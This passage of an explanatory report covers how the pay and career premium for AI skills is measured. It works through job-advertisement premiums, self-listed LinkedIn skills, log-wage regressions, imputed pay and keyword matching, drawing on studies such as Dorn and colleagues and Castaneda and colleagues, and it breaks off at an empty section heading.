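# Are AI skills rewarded in careers? How to measure it, and what self-declared skill lists can show

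## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

The career value of AI skills is the difference they make to a person's pay, promotion and chances of getting hired. Economists have long asked what difference schooling and work experience make. The question became popular for AI skills after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and employers' demand partly justifies the interest. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025), in *Pay and Beyond*, analysed about ten million US job advertisements and found that the share asking for AI skills was 1 to 1.5 percent before the release and nearly 3.5 percent by the end of 2025. Over the same years, consultancies, job platforms and technology companies have published many figures on how well AI skills pay. Most are claims that people with AI skills are X percent, or X times, more likely to get hired, win promotion or earn more.

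Google made a typical claim in February 2026. With the polling company Ipsos, it had surveyed 4,464 employed American adults two months earlier, and it classed 5 percent of them as "AI fluent". Fore (2026), in *Just 5% of workers have this skill, according to Google*, reported that these workers were 4.5 times as likely to have a higher salary. Allwork.Space, in *Only 5% of Workers Are ‘AI Fluent,’ Google Study Finds* (2026), reported that they were four times as likely to get promoted. A blog post on the same survey is titled *Only 5% of Workers Are AI Fluent. They Earn 4.5x More*. The post itself gives them as 4.5 times as likely to report higher wages, which is a much weaker claim than earning 4.5 times as much.

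Even the accurate version omits the underlying percentages, and a ratio of 4.5 could compare 9 percent with 2 percent or 90 percent with 20. The pay and promotion figures are based on workers' own reports to Ipsos. The promotions had already happened, whereas Allwork.Space's wording refers to future ones. The promotion could easily have come first, with the new post bringing the software licence and the training.

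Several other reports link AI to better pay or hiring. SUCCESS's *The AI Skills Premium* (2026) reports a wage premium of 62 percent, and the consulting firm PwC links AI to higher wages in *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026). According to LinkedIn, members who list AI literacy skills are 78 percent more likely to get hired (Rijo, *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*, 2026). The pay-data company Payscale, however, found that 55 percent of employers offered no premium for AI ability, even though more than 60 percent of the companies it surveyed had changed their job listings to ask for it, according to CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*. These results do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

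### Three quantities behind one headline

One measure of the reward for AI skills is the advertised premium, the difference in pay between job advertisements that mention AI skills and those that do not. Only about 36 percent of the advertisements that Castaneda and colleagues collected give a salary. An advertised salary is also just the employer's initial offer, so researchers cannot tell from it who took the job, what pay they agreed on, or whether they had the skill.

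Another quantity is the pay of people who list the skill. Studies of it use skill lists, the sets of skills people enter on a profile or résumé, normally without any test. In *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles*, Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2025) studied the profiles of 8.85 million US college graduates who held jobs in 2019 and found that those who listed more skills of any kind tended to hold better-paid jobs. They did not see anyone's actual pay, so they used what economists call imputed pay, in this case estimates the data company Revelio Labs made mainly from job title and employer.

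Most readers have a third quantity in mind, which is what the skill itself adds to a career. This is the difference between the career a person has with the skill and the career the same person would have had without it. Nobody can observe both. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, explain why neither advertisements nor profiles can show this difference. People who pick up AI skills may be more motivated or more adaptable, or may have had access to elite universities. Employers that ask for AI skills may differ from other employers in ways that raise pay regardless of those skills.

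The advertised premium can be large even when a skill adds almost nothing, if rich firms happen to be the ones advertising for it. It can also be zero when the skill matters a great deal. If every employer came to expect some competence with AI tools and none paid extra for it, a worker without the skill would struggle to find a job. A company setting a salary budget needs to know the advertised premium, but someone deciding whether to spend six months on a course needs to know the effect of the skill.

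### Specialist and user-level skill

"AI skill" also covers two different abilities. Specialist skill is the ability to build AI systems, for example by training a neural network to find tumours in medical scans. User-level skill is the ability to use AI systems well in other work, for example when an office assistant has a chatbot draft the weekly report and then corrects the draft.

LinkedIn has made much the same distinction since 2023, between "AI engineering" and "AI literacy" skills, according to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). Hood, in *Sustainability and AI*, gives machine learning, computer vision and neural networks as examples of AI engineering, and ChatGPT, prompt engineering, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot as examples of AI literacy. The two groups do not match occupations neatly. Stephany and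 colleagues wrote fictitious résumés for software engineers, and the AI skills these could list included both AI-assisted debugging, a user-level skill, and machine learning with PyTorch, a specialist one.

Specialist skill typically needs long technical training and is concentrated in jobs that paid well before ChatGPT existed, whereas a person can pick up a fair amount of user-level skill in weeks, in almost any office job. LinkedIn's hiring figure concerns AI literacy, so it is about user-level skill. Castaneda and colleagues count any advertisement that names at least one of 279 AI and machine-learning skills, so a vacancy for a machine-learning engineer counts the same as a marketing vacancy that names a single such skill. Any premium estimated from that mixture may not apply to a marketing assistant.

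### Human capital and signalling

Why would a skill raise pay at all? Economists have two standard answers.

The older theory is human capital theory, which Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It holds that people become more productive by investing in schooling and learning on the job, and that higher output leads to higher pay. An assistant who automates a report that used to take half a day can spend that time on other work, so the employer can afford to pay more. Whether the employer does so depends on competition. Becker distinguished skills that are useful in many firms from skills that are useful in only one, and rival employers will bid only for the first kind. Familiarity with widely sold AI tools is useful in a very wide range of firms, so the theory implies that workers should collect much of the gain while the skill is scarce. Once most applicants have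 it, no employer needs to pay extra. Payscale's result fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if employers wanted the skill and could not yet tell who has it.

Researchers can rarely observe skill directly, so for decades they have used years of education and years of work as stand-ins. Skill lists offer a more direct view. Dorn and colleagues found that the average number of listed skills rises with age and then levels off, much as earnings do over a working life. The listed skills also accounted for more of the variation in imputed pay than detailed measures of education and experience did. This is decent evidence that skill lists carry information about human capital, at least on average across millions of people and all kinds of skill, but it doesn't show that a single entry, such as "ChatGPT", is very informative.

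The other answer is signalling, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. An employer choosing between strangers cannot see how able they are, so it looks for a visible mark that able people are more likely to have. Such a mark works when it is harder for less able people to get. Suppose an employer pays $60,000 to applicants it believes to be able and $50,000 to the rest. A certificate takes effort worth $4,000 to an able applicant and $15,000 to a less able one. The able applicant gains $6,000 by getting it, and the less able one would lose $5,000. Only able applicants get the certificate, so the employer's belief is correct. This result holds even if the course taught nothing useful.

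Unlike earning a certificate, typing two words into a profile takes almost no effort for anyone, so in the simple model everybody does it and the employer learns nothing. Real cases probably fall between these two, since an interviewer can ask about an entry and colleagues can see a public profile. Stephany and colleagues draw on a 2019 model by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, who call this intermediate situation "muddled information". In their model, the easier it becomes to manipulate a mark, the more the mark reflects skill at manipulation and the less it reflects ability. AI makes this problem worse because it lets anyone produce a polished résumé.

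Human capital theory and signalling theory both predict that people who list AI skills earn more than people who do not. Under human capital theory, they earn more because the skills make them more productive. Under signalling theory, they earn more because listing the skills changes what employers believe about them, even if the skills add nothing to their output. The size of the pay gap therefore cannot show which theory is right, since a gap of 5 percent or 50 percent is consistent with either.

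Human capital theory and signalling can be told apart where their predictions differ. If workers learn the skill but their profiles stay the same, human capital theory predicts that their pay will rise once the extra output shows, while pure signalling predicts no change. If the skill is added to the résumés of people whose ability has not changed, signalling predicts more interviews, while human capital theory on its own gives no reason to expect any. A signal has most of its influence before the employer has seen the person's output, and that influence should fade afterwards, whereas a productive skill should continue to earn higher pay. Both mechanisms may well operate together, in proportions that differ between a specialist and an office assistant.

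### Reading a log-wage regression

Most published premiums come from a single statistical tool, and an invented example shows why it is needed. A town has 100 software engineers and 100 office assistants. Forty of the engineers list an AI skill and earn $110,000 each, while the other sixty earn $100,000. Ten of the assistants list an AI skill and earn $44,000 each, while the other ninety earn $40,000. The fifty people who list the skill average $96,800 and everyone else averages $64,000, so the raw gap, meaning the difference with nothing held constant, is 51 percent. Within each occupation, the difference is exactly 10 percent. The rest of the raw gap arises because engineers list AI skills more often and earn more even without them.

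A log-wage regression carries out this kind of comparison for many factors at once. In its simplest form it looks like this:

ln(pay) = a + b × AI + c × education + d × experience + … + e

The left side is the natural logarithm of a person's pay, or of advertised pay. AI equals 1 for someone with the skill and 0 for someone without it. The baseline is a, c and d measure how pay changes with education and experience, and e is everything the equation leaves out. The dots stand for further factors, such as occupation, industry, place and year. The number of interest is b, the difference in log pay between two people who differ in the skill but match on every other factor in the equation. It is called an adjusted premium when it is estimated with such factors included. In the invented town, with occupation in the equation, b is 0.095.

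"Holding constant" is a slightly misleading name for this, since the other factors still vary from person to person. One can get the same b in three steps. First, one predicts how likely each person is to have the skill from education, experience and the other factors. Second, one predicts each person's pay from the same factors. Third, one checks whether people who have the skill more often than predicted also earn more than predicted. Once occupation is in the equation, an occupation in which everyone or no one has the skill contributes nothing to b, because it has no workers with the skill to compare with workers without it.

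The equation uses the logarithm of pay because pay differences tend to be proportional. The 10 percent premium in the example is worth $4,000 to an assistant and $10,000 to an engineer, but on the log scale it is 0.095 for both. The percentage difference in pay is 100 × (e^b − 1), where e is about 2.718 and is unrelated to the leftover term in the equation. Economists often express b in log points, which are hundredths of a unit on the log scale. Small values are close to percentages, so 5 log points is 5.1 percent, but the gap grows with larger values. A b of 0.26, or 26 log points, is about 30 percent, and 60 log points is 82 percent. The percentage also depends on which group is the baseline. If jobs with the skill pay 30 percent more than jobs without it, the jobs without it pay 23 percent less.

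Castaneda and colleagues estimated b at between 0.258 and 0.292, or 29 to 34 percent, depending on which job benefit they also included in the equation. They describe their adjusted premium at the end of 2025 as almost 30 percent in one place and as approaching 0.3 in another. If the 0.3 is a log coefficient, the percentage is 35, and it is easy to make an error of this size when reporting a paper's figure in a headline.

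An adjusted premium accounts only for the factors in the equation. Castaneda and colleagues held constant the education and experience that employers asked for, along with industry, state and year, but not occupation. A hospital's vacancy for a data scientist could therefore count as comparable to the same hospital's vacancy for a nurse if both asked for a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. Motivation, which no advertisement or profile records, ends up in the leftover term e. If motivated people are more likely both to learn AI skills and to earn well, b will also reflect the effect of motivation on pay. Economists call such a factor a confounder. The adjusted premium equals the effect of the skill only if no confounder remains in e, and the regression can't show whether one does.

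### What would count as getting ahead

The word "career" in these claims can refer to four outcomes: getting hired, pay growth, promotion and seniority.

According to the OECD's note, LinkedIn counts members as hired when they add a new employer to their profile in the same period in which the job began. This leaves out someone who updates a profile a year late and includes someone who takes a worse job after a layoff. The count also doesn't show how many applications people sent. If people who list AI skills apply for twice as many jobs, they will find new ones more often even if employers don't care about the skill.

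Pay growth, the change in one person's pay over time, is a better guide to advancement than the level of pay, because a high earner may have been one long before learning anything about AI. But pay growth is harder to observe. Job advertisements give only starting offers, and pay imputed from job title and employer misses most raises within the same post.

Promotion means a move to a higher position, usually with the same employer. On a profile it appears as a new title, though titles aren't consistent across firms. One firm may call people "senior" after two years and another after ten. Seniority is a person's job level on a given date. Measuring it takes only one copy of each person's profile, but senior people have also had more years to add skills to their lists.

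The four outcomes need not move together. A worker who changes employer every year for the same pay and title has many hires but shows no progress on the other three outcomes.

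## Choosing which skills count and turning a skill list into a measure

A log-wage regression needs a 1 or a 0 for each person's AI skill, but a profile contains phrases that its owner typed in, such as "Budgeting", "Python" and "ChatGPT". Researchers have to decide which phrases count as AI skills, find them in all their spellings, and reduce each list to a number. Two careful researchers using the same people and salaries can estimate premiums of 4 percent and 87 percent solely because they counted different phrases as AI skills.

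### Choosing the skills

Most researchers start with a list of AI keywords and count any profile or advertisement that contains at least one of them, which O'Kane (2024) calls the "basket-of-skills" approach. The main alternative is to go by occupation, but this misses the accountant who has taught herself machine learning and includes people who only work alongside AI developers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*, the group replaced an approach based on a broad range of occupations with a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to identify advertisements for AI development more precisely. This may suit specialist skill, but hardly any occupations are specific to user-level skill, so keywords are difficult to avoid when measuring it.

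Where a platform has already sorted its skills, a researcher can adopt its groups. LinkedIn's taxonomists have sorted more than 41,000 standardised skills into 249 groups, including AI engineering and AI literacy, according to *LinkedIn data*. Coarser groups are much less useful here. In a chapter on how people advertise their skills, the OECD used a LinkedIn scheme with only five groups. Researchers can't use that scheme to estimate a premium for AI skills, because it puts artificial intelligence under "disruptive" skills with robotics and genetic engineering.

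The AI literacy group described in *LinkedIn data* has ten terms. Two are activities, generative art and prompt engineering. The other eight are products or models: the chatbots ChatGPT and Google Bard, the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, the image generators DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Such names go out of date quickly. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024. *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the ten literacy terms that grew fastest on LinkedIn profiles in OECD countries that year, including Anthropic Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Only one of the ten, GitHub Copilot, is on the older list. A researcher who applied the older list to 2024 profiles would have classed many keen users of AI tools as unskilled.

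Product names also leave out most of what using AI well involves. Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for College Graduates* (2026) lists 26 skills for typical non-technical employees, in categories such as evaluating and improving the quality of output and redesigning workflows. An entry reading "ChatGPT" suggests that someone has used the tool, but it doesn't show whether she can tell a good answer from a bad one.

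LinkedIn's "AI engineering" doesn't quite match specialist skill either. In *The AI Workforce*, the fastest-growing engineering terms include Custom GPTs, AI Productivity, AI Strategy and Responsible AI. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions, without programming. LinkedIn counts a member as "AI engineering talent" if the profile has at least two AI engineering skills or the member has ever held an AI job. A management consultant who lists AI Strategy and Responsible AI would therefore qualify even if they had never built an AI system.

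Studies of job advertisements also need a skill list, and many published figures use one from Lightcast, a company that collects online advertisements and worker profiles. Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* describes a list of over 300 AI skills and counts any job that requires at least one of them as an AI job. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the results, notes that the definition also covers AI ethics and governance. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5 percent of US advertisements mention an AI skill, a rise of 55 percent in a year, which implies about 1.6 percent the year before. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 0.22 percent for generative AI skills alone in 2024, roughly a seventh of that 1.6 percent.

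The published shares for profiles and advertisements differ partly because the rules do:

| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rijo, reporting LinkedIn's figure | An AI skill on the profile | 1.2% of members, 2026 |
| *The AI Workforce* | Two AI engineering skills, or an AI job now or in the past | 0.7% of members, 2024 |
| Lightcast, wide list | Any AI skill in a US advertisement | 2.5% of advertisements, 2025 |
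| Lightcast, generative AI only | Any generative AI skill in an advertisement | 0.22% of advertisements, 2024 |
| Castaneda and colleagues | Any of 279 AI and machine-learning skills in a US advertisement | Nearly 3.5% of advertisements, end of 2025 |

An invented company of 1,000 employees shows how the definition of AI skill changes the measured premium. Ten employees build AI systems and earn $150,000 each, forty use AI tools well in ordinary office jobs and earn $84,000, and the other 950 do neither and earn $80,000. A narrow definition that counts only the ten specialists gives a raw pay gap of 87 percent over everyone else. A wide definition that counts all fifty gives 21.5 percent. A researcher interested only in user-level skill would compare the forty with the rest, and would find a gap of 4 percent with the specialists in the comparison group or 5 percent without them. All four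 figures are correct, but the 87 percent would badly mislead an office worker who took it as the likely return to a course on prompting.

Skill lists also grow. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* (2025) mentions over 350 AI skills in nine clusters, while its *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, whose analysis runs to April 2026, uses more than 400 in ten. PwC reported in the methodology for *The Fearless Future* (2025) that expanding its list had raised the number of jobs it classed as AI jobs. Growth in AI jobs between two editions of such a report can therefore come from the labour market or from a longer list. Applying today's list to both years removes most of the problem, but that list may lack words people used for similar work five years ago.

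Some measures show how much the share of people with AI skills has grown but not how large it is. In LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023), a country scores 10 on the AI Skills Index if its share of members with at least two AI skills has grown tenfold since January 2016. That share might have gone from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 10 percent.

The denominator needs as much care as the skill list, because many people leave the skills section of their profile empty, and an empty section is not evidence that they lack a skill. Dorn and colleagues found at least one skill on only 49 percent of otherwise usable profiles. The OECD chapter therefore reports its measures both for all members and for only those who have already listed at least one skill. Among the latter, the probability of adding skills rose from 1.5 percent in 2018 to 3.2 percent in 2023. People in Japan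 and Korea add skills less often and have shorter lists, which the OECD links to employers there hiring more by formal credentials. A low share of Japanese profiles with an AI entry could therefore reflect how people in Japan use LinkedIn.

LinkedIn released its 1.2 percent figure without a methodology section, as Rijo noted. If the figure covers all 1.4 billion members, it amounts to about 17 million people, and the share among members who list any skills must be higher. The release doesn't include enough information to work out how much higher.

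### Matching the text

After choosing the terms, the researcher has to find them in the profiles. LinkedIn suggests common terms as a member starts typing, which standardizes many spellings, but members can enter anything. Dorn and colleagues found 1.8 million different text strings for skills on 8.85 million profiles.

Researchers usually put all the text in lower case, remove punctuation, and map variants such as "ML" and "machine-learning" to a single term. They then either match whole entries or search inside them. Matching whole entries to "ChatGPT" misses "ChatGPT for HR". Searching inside entries for the letters "ai" picks up "retail", "email marketing" and "training". A whole-word search avoids that, but it still picks up "Ai", which some designers write for Adobe Illustrator. Even a correctly spelled term can be ambiguous. Hood gives "classification" as an example of an AI engineering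 skill, but it is also a librarian's skill.

False matches matter more for AI than for common skills because so few people list it. Suppose 1,200 of 100,000 profiles have a genuine AI entry, and a search term wrongly picks up half a percent of the others. That adds 494 profiles, so 29 percent of the AI group never claimed the skill. If those people earn the same as people who don't list AI, the raw pay gap also shrinks by about 29 percent. Reading a few hundred matched entries by hand catches most of these errors. It does not identify people who claim the skill but don't have it.

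A researcher can also derive the groups from the data. *Six questions about the demand for artificial intelligence skills in labour markets*, an OECD working paper, applied language-processing software to millions of job advertisements, partly to see how different AI skills combine. Dorn and colleagues wanted to describe skills of every kind, so they used groups that Revelio Labs had formed from the profiles. Revelio Labs took the 10,500 most common strings, which make up more than 90 percent of all skill entries on US profiles. A program called Word2Vec then gave each string a set of numbers based on which other strings appear alongside it, so strings that appear with the same others get similar numbers. "Auditing" and "accounts payable", for example, tend to occur on the same profiles. A second program grouped similar strings until 50 clusters were left.

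Three of the clusters grouped skills by language (Spanish, French and Portuguese), so Dorn and colleagues dropped the profiles that used them. They then added one cluster for all the rarer strings, which made 48. This method avoids arguments about which terms belong on a list, but someone still has to check the clusters. One is named "U.s, software development life cycle", and they could only guess that "U.s" stands for "user stories", a term from software design. The method also has a drawback for studying new skills, since a tool that few people have listed yet ends up in the cluster of rarer strings.

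Dorn and colleagues next ranked the 48 clusters by how unevenly they are spread across 336 occupations, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 when a cluster is concentrated in a few occupations. The cluster around Microsoft Office and customer service scores 0.13, and the one around Java Enterprise Edition scores 0.78. They called the third of clusters with the highest scores specific skills. Of the rest, they labelled the seven most typical of top executives managerial and the other 25 general. The average profile has 4.1 specific skills, 4.6 managerial ones and about 11 general ones. The same test could be run on AI terms today, and "PyTorch" would probably score high and "ChatGPT" much lower.

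### Any skill, number of skills, share of skills

The next step is to turn the matched entries into a variable. Its three usual forms can rank the same people quite differently, as in these invented profiles.

| Profile | Skills listed | AI entries | Any AI skill | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 20 | ChatGPT | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Analyst | 5 | Machine learning | 1 | 1 | 20% |
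| Engineer | 40 | Deep learning, TensorFlow, PyTorch, computer vision | 1 | 4 | 10% |

The "any AI skill" measure counts the engineer, the analyst and the recruiter equally. It is easy to explain and gives the kind of premium that headlines report, but it mixes the engineer's specialist skill with the recruiter's user-level skill. Requiring two entries, as LinkedIn does for AI engineering, excludes some people who added a fashionable word on a whim, but it also counts the analyst, who lists only one, as having no AI skills.

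The number of AI entries separates the engineer from the others. But a regression with a single coefficient on that number assumes that the fourth entry is worth as much as the first. The engineer's four entries may describe one ability in four ways, since TensorFlow and PyTorch are both deep learning tools. Separate indicators for one, two, and three or more entries avoid the assumption of equal value, if each group has enough people.

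The share measures how much of a person's self-description is about AI. The analyst ranks first on this measure, mostly because his list is short. If the engineer adds "public speaking", his share falls even though he knows as much about AI as before. Shares are more useful for describing a whole range of skills, and Dorn and colleagues used them together with the total number of skills. They also tried the number of entries in each cluster, but shares fitted the pay data better because a few people with very many entries in one cluster had less influence on the result.

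The "any" measure also partly reflects list length, because a person with 37 entries has had many more chances to include an AI term than a person with seven. Dorn and colleagues found that each additional skill listed goes with a job that pays about 0.67 log points more. If people who list AI skills have ten more entries than others on average, list length alone would produce a pay gap of nearly 7 percent, even if AI entries had no connection with pay. Adding the total skill count to the regression is a fairly easy way to deal with this.

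A fourth measure, LinkedIn's "AI skills penetration", is the share of AI skills among the 50 skills most characteristic of an occupation. LinkedIn ranks skills by multiplying how often each appears in the occupation by a factor that is larger the rarer the skill is elsewhere, which lowers the rank of common skills such as Microsoft Word. If four of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, penetration is 4/50, or 8 percent, as *LinkedIn data* explains. This does not mean that 8 percent of engineers have AI skills. If every engineer listed machine learning and no other AI term, penetration would be 2 percent.

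### What the skill count tracks

These choices are worth making only if skill lists contain real information, and Dorn and colleagues provide the largest test of that. They used public LinkedIn profiles that Revelio Labs copied between January and September 2019, including 61.9 million profiles of people with jobs in the United States. They kept college graduates aged 23 to 64 with usable dates and education details and at least one listed skill. That left 8.85 million, or 13.6 percent of all employed US graduates in the age range. The sample was younger than graduates in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (37.5 years old on average against 41.9) and included more men (54 percent against 48). The average profile listed 20 skills, with a tenth listing seven or fewer and a tenth listing 37 or more.

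The skill count rises with age, from 14.6 at ages 23 to 24 to 22.3 at ages 49 to 50, and then stays nearly flat. The profiles are a snapshot from 2019, so this compares younger and older people rather than following anyone over time, and older graduates may always have described themselves more fully. Career breaks offer a better clue that experience matters. People with 20 years of actual work list about one more skill than people who graduated 20 years ago, some of whom have spent time out of work. Among graduates in their thirties, those with substantial breaks list over three fewer skills than others of the same age.

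The number of skills people list also rises with education, up to the master's degree. Graduates with a two-year associate's degree list 18.3 skills, those with a bachelor's degree 19.6 and those with a master's 21.3, or about 0.7 more skills for each year of study. People with doctorates and professional degrees list fewer skills than those with a master's, but about twice the proportion of specific skills, so the type of skill does reflect the extra training.

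These are differences between averages, and they predict little about individuals. Education and experience together account for only 5.2 percent of the variation in how many skills people list. The rest may reflect real differences in skill, or differences in how much effort people put into their profiles. The count can even rank groups in the wrong order. Among people with similar degrees, fields and experience, graduates of the ten top-ranked US colleges list slightly fewer skills than graduates of lower-ranked ones, although they hold considerably better-paid jobs.

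On average, each extra skill goes with 0.67 log points more imputed pay, so a person with 37 skills would be in a job paying about 22 percent more than a person with seven. Part of that difference comes from which skills the longer lists contain, and part from education and experience. Holding all of these constant reduces the figure to 0.32 log points per skill, and the difference between 37 skills and seven to about 10 percent.

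Pay varies far more with which skills people list than with how many. Dorn and colleagues estimated how pay varies with the share of a person's listed skills in each cluster, using customer satisfaction and retention as the baseline. On a list of 20 skills, replacing one customer-satisfaction entry with one from the cluster around SQL and software development is associated with about 6.3 log points more pay. Adding one entry without changing the mix is associated with only 0.4 log points more. A skill count, which some researchers use as a measure of ability, therefore discards most of the useful information in the list.

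They then compared skill lists with education and experience as predictors of pay. They judged each equation by its explained variation, the proportion of the differences in log pay between people that it accounts for. They fitted each equation to a random 70 percent of the profiles and tested it on the other 30 percent, so an equation could not do well just by memorising the data.

| Factors in the equation | Variation in imputed pay explained |
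|---|---|
| Type of degree and years since graduation | 14.2% |
| Skill count, share of specific skills, share of managerial skills | 17.2% |
| Detailed education and experience (42 variables, including field of study and college ranking) | 23.5% |
| Skill count and shares for the separate clusters | 25.3% |
| Detailed education, experience and skills together | 32.5% |

Three numbers taken from a skill list therefore predict pay better than the type of degree and years since graduation. When both sets of measures are more detailed, skills lead by less than two percentage points. Adding skills to detailed education and experience raises the explained variation by 9 percentage points, and adding education and experience to skills raises it by 7.2, so each contains a good deal of information that the other lacks. The lead of skills was wider with a more flexible method, which averages the predictions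 of 500 decision trees. Skills then explained 29.7 percent of the variation in pay, compared with 23.4 percent for education and experience.

Much of this predictive power comes from skills distinguishing between occupations. Lawyers, for example, list legal research and are well paid. When Dorn and colleagues looked only at pay differences within occupations, detailed skills explained 10.6 percent of the variation, and detailed education and experience explained 10.9 percent. Skills explained more only under the more flexible method. This matters for AI skills because people usually want to know whether listing AI would distinguish them from others doing similar work.

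### Pay that nobody observed

Revelio Labs imputes pay with a model that predicts annual salary from job title, company, location, time in the job and year. It trained the model on salaries from visa applications, workers' own reports and job advertisements. The model does not use the person's skills, education or gender.

Suppose two marketing managers joined the same firm in the same city in the same month. One of them learned to automate the firm's campaign reports with AI and got an $8,000 raise for it. The model assigns both managers the same salary because its inputs are the same for both. A researcher comparing those salaries would find no premium, however large the raise was. Imputed pay can reflect a skill only if the skill leads to a change in those inputs, such as a better title, a better-paying firm or a more expensive city. Even then, the model assigns the usual pay for the new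 job, which may differ from what the person actually earns.

Dorn and colleagues call the measure "job-based earnings" for this reason. They checked it against a cruder measure, which gives each worker the average pay of their occupation in the American Community Survey. The two have a correlation of 0.89 across occupations, so the model gets pay differences between occupations roughly right. The gender pay gap gives some idea of how much it misses. Among college graduates in full-time, year-round work, women earn 30.3 log points less than men in the survey but 21.7 less in the imputed data. The imputed data therefore miss more than a quarter of the gap, presumably because that part arises between people in the same kind of job.

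For AI skills, the error could also go in the opposite direction. If employers put "AI" in the titles of their best-paid vacancies, a model that learns partly from advertisements will predict higher pay for those titles. People who add AI to both their job title and their skill list would then seem to earn more, even if their actual pay were no higher. Anyone who uses imputed pay for AI skills should at least check whether the premium remains after excluding people whose titles mention AI.

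### The case for skill lists and the reasons for doubt

Dorn and colleagues conclude that listed skills are "not just noise", and their evidence goes beyond the age and pay patterns. They cite a LinkedIn figure that 48 percent of recruiters on the platform explicitly use skills data when filling vacancies, which suggests that the entries have some value. Colleagues can also see public profiles and endorse the skills on them, so anyone who exaggerates wildly risks embarrassment. Finally, the researchers repeated their main analyses on the 3.2 million people who had changed employer within the previous two years, and so had a recent reason to update their profiles, and found the same patterns.

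Women in the sample list 0.5 fewer skills than men at age 23 to 26 and 3.1 fewer by age 43 to 44. The researchers also tested whether this gap arises because men exaggerate more. If so, they argue, employers would notice, and an extra skill would go with a smaller increase in pay for men than for women. They found about the same increase for both. They think the gap is more likely to arise because mothers work fewer hours and so gain skills more slowly. In a rough calculation that removes the effect of motherhood on hours, the gap almost disappears. The test for exaggeration is limited because pay is imputed, so it can detect employers' scepticism only in which jobs men get, not in what they are paid within a job.

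Some of the doubts are the authors' own. People list skills in unequal detail. If one person writes "MS Office" and another writes "MS Word" and "MS Excel", the second has a higher skill count for the same knowledge. People also leave out basic skills that everyone in their position has, so an expert's list can be shorter than a beginner's. And they have no common standard for how well they must know a skill before listing it.

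How much this matters depends on the comparison. Write s for the number of skills a person would have by a common standard and e for the part that comes from reporting habits, so that the profile shows s + e. In a comparison of two large groups, the average difference is

(s̄₁ − s̄₂) + (ē₁ − ē₂)

where the bars mark group averages. If reporting habits are the same on average in both groups, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is sound, however unreliable each individual list may be. Dorn and colleagues rely on this when they compare age groups, and it is reasonable there.

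In a regression across individuals, the habits do not cancel out. If e is unrelated to both s and pay, it shrinks the estimated link with pay towards zero, multiplying it by var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)), where var is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between people. If habits account for half the variance in skill counts, an estimate of 0.67 log points would mean a true figure of 1.34. But e may well be related to pay. Ambitious people hoping for a better job have the most reason to fill in their profiles thoroughly, and they may also earn more for other reasons. In that case the estimate could be too high.

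Studies of AI skills face a harder version of the problem because they group people by whether they list an AI skill, so the groups necessarily differ in their reporting habits. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the difference between people who list AI skills and people who don't, but it still doesn't measure the difference between people who have the skills and people who lack them.

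Dorn and colleagues' data come from 2019, before ChatGPT, so they cannot settle whether AI entries in skill lists are informative. They found no terms related to machine learning or artificial intelligence among the most common strings in any of their clusters, and suggest that the technologies were not yet in broad enough use. The study's support for skill lists in general therefore barely extends to AI entries. A whole list can be informative even if some of its entries are nearly uninformative, and AI entries are still rare. The smallest cluster in the study appears on 2.8 percent of profiles, more than twice the 1.2 percent of LinkedIn members who now list an AI skill, so uninformative AI entries would barely have affected the study's overall results.

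The meaning of an AI entry in a skill list may also change over time. In its chapter on skill lists, the OECD expects that as technical skills become common, employers will assume people have them and people will have less need to list them, as happened long ago with word processing. If the same happens with ChatGPT, the most experienced users will be among the first to drop it from their profiles. An entry that identified early adopters in 2023 could then identify beginners a few years later, and a researcher who pooled profiles from all those years would estimate a single premium that wasn't accurate for any of them.

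## Reading the pay premium in job advertisements

When a job advertisement states pay, the figure applies to that particular post, so researchers don't have to estimate it from a job title as they do with profile data. Even so, estimates of the pay premium from advertisements range from less than 2 percent to 121 percent. Much of that spread comes from what each researcher chose to compare.

### How an advertisement becomes data

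*New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) describes how Lightcast builds its database, which most of the estimates below use. The company's software copies advertisements from more than 220,000 websites, deletes repeats within a 60-day window, and extracts details such as the job title, employer, place and skills. It recognises more than 33,000 skills. Lightcast estimates that since 2013 it has captured 92.6 percent of the openings in the US government's vacancy survey. The jobs it misses are often at small firms that don't advertise online.

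Most researchers, including Castaneda and colleagues, then check each advertisement for at least one skill from a list of AI skills. In *LLM Meets Job Advertisements*, a working paper from the UN-affiliated institute UNU-MERIT, Rony (2026) instead had GPT-4 extract and sort the skills in UK advertisements from 2016 to 2022, and found AI skills in about 3 percent of the advertisements.

An advertisement can also mention AI without asking for any AI skill. Since January 2026, Ontario has required many employers to state in their advertisements what they will pay and whether they use AI to screen applicants. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that some of the sectors with the largest increases in stated pay also had the largest increases in mentions of AI, and traced both to this legislation. A crude search for "AI" would count a warehouse vacancy as an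 AI job if the advertisement disclosed that the employer uses AI to screen applicants.

When an advertisement gave a pay range, Koll and colleagues used the midpoint. They converted pay to an hourly rate, dividing annual salaries by 2,080 (52 weeks of 40 hours). A post offering $60,000 to $80,000 is therefore recorded as $70,000 a year, or $33.65 an hour. Advertisements that state no pay are left out of the data.

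### Gaps with little or nothing held constant

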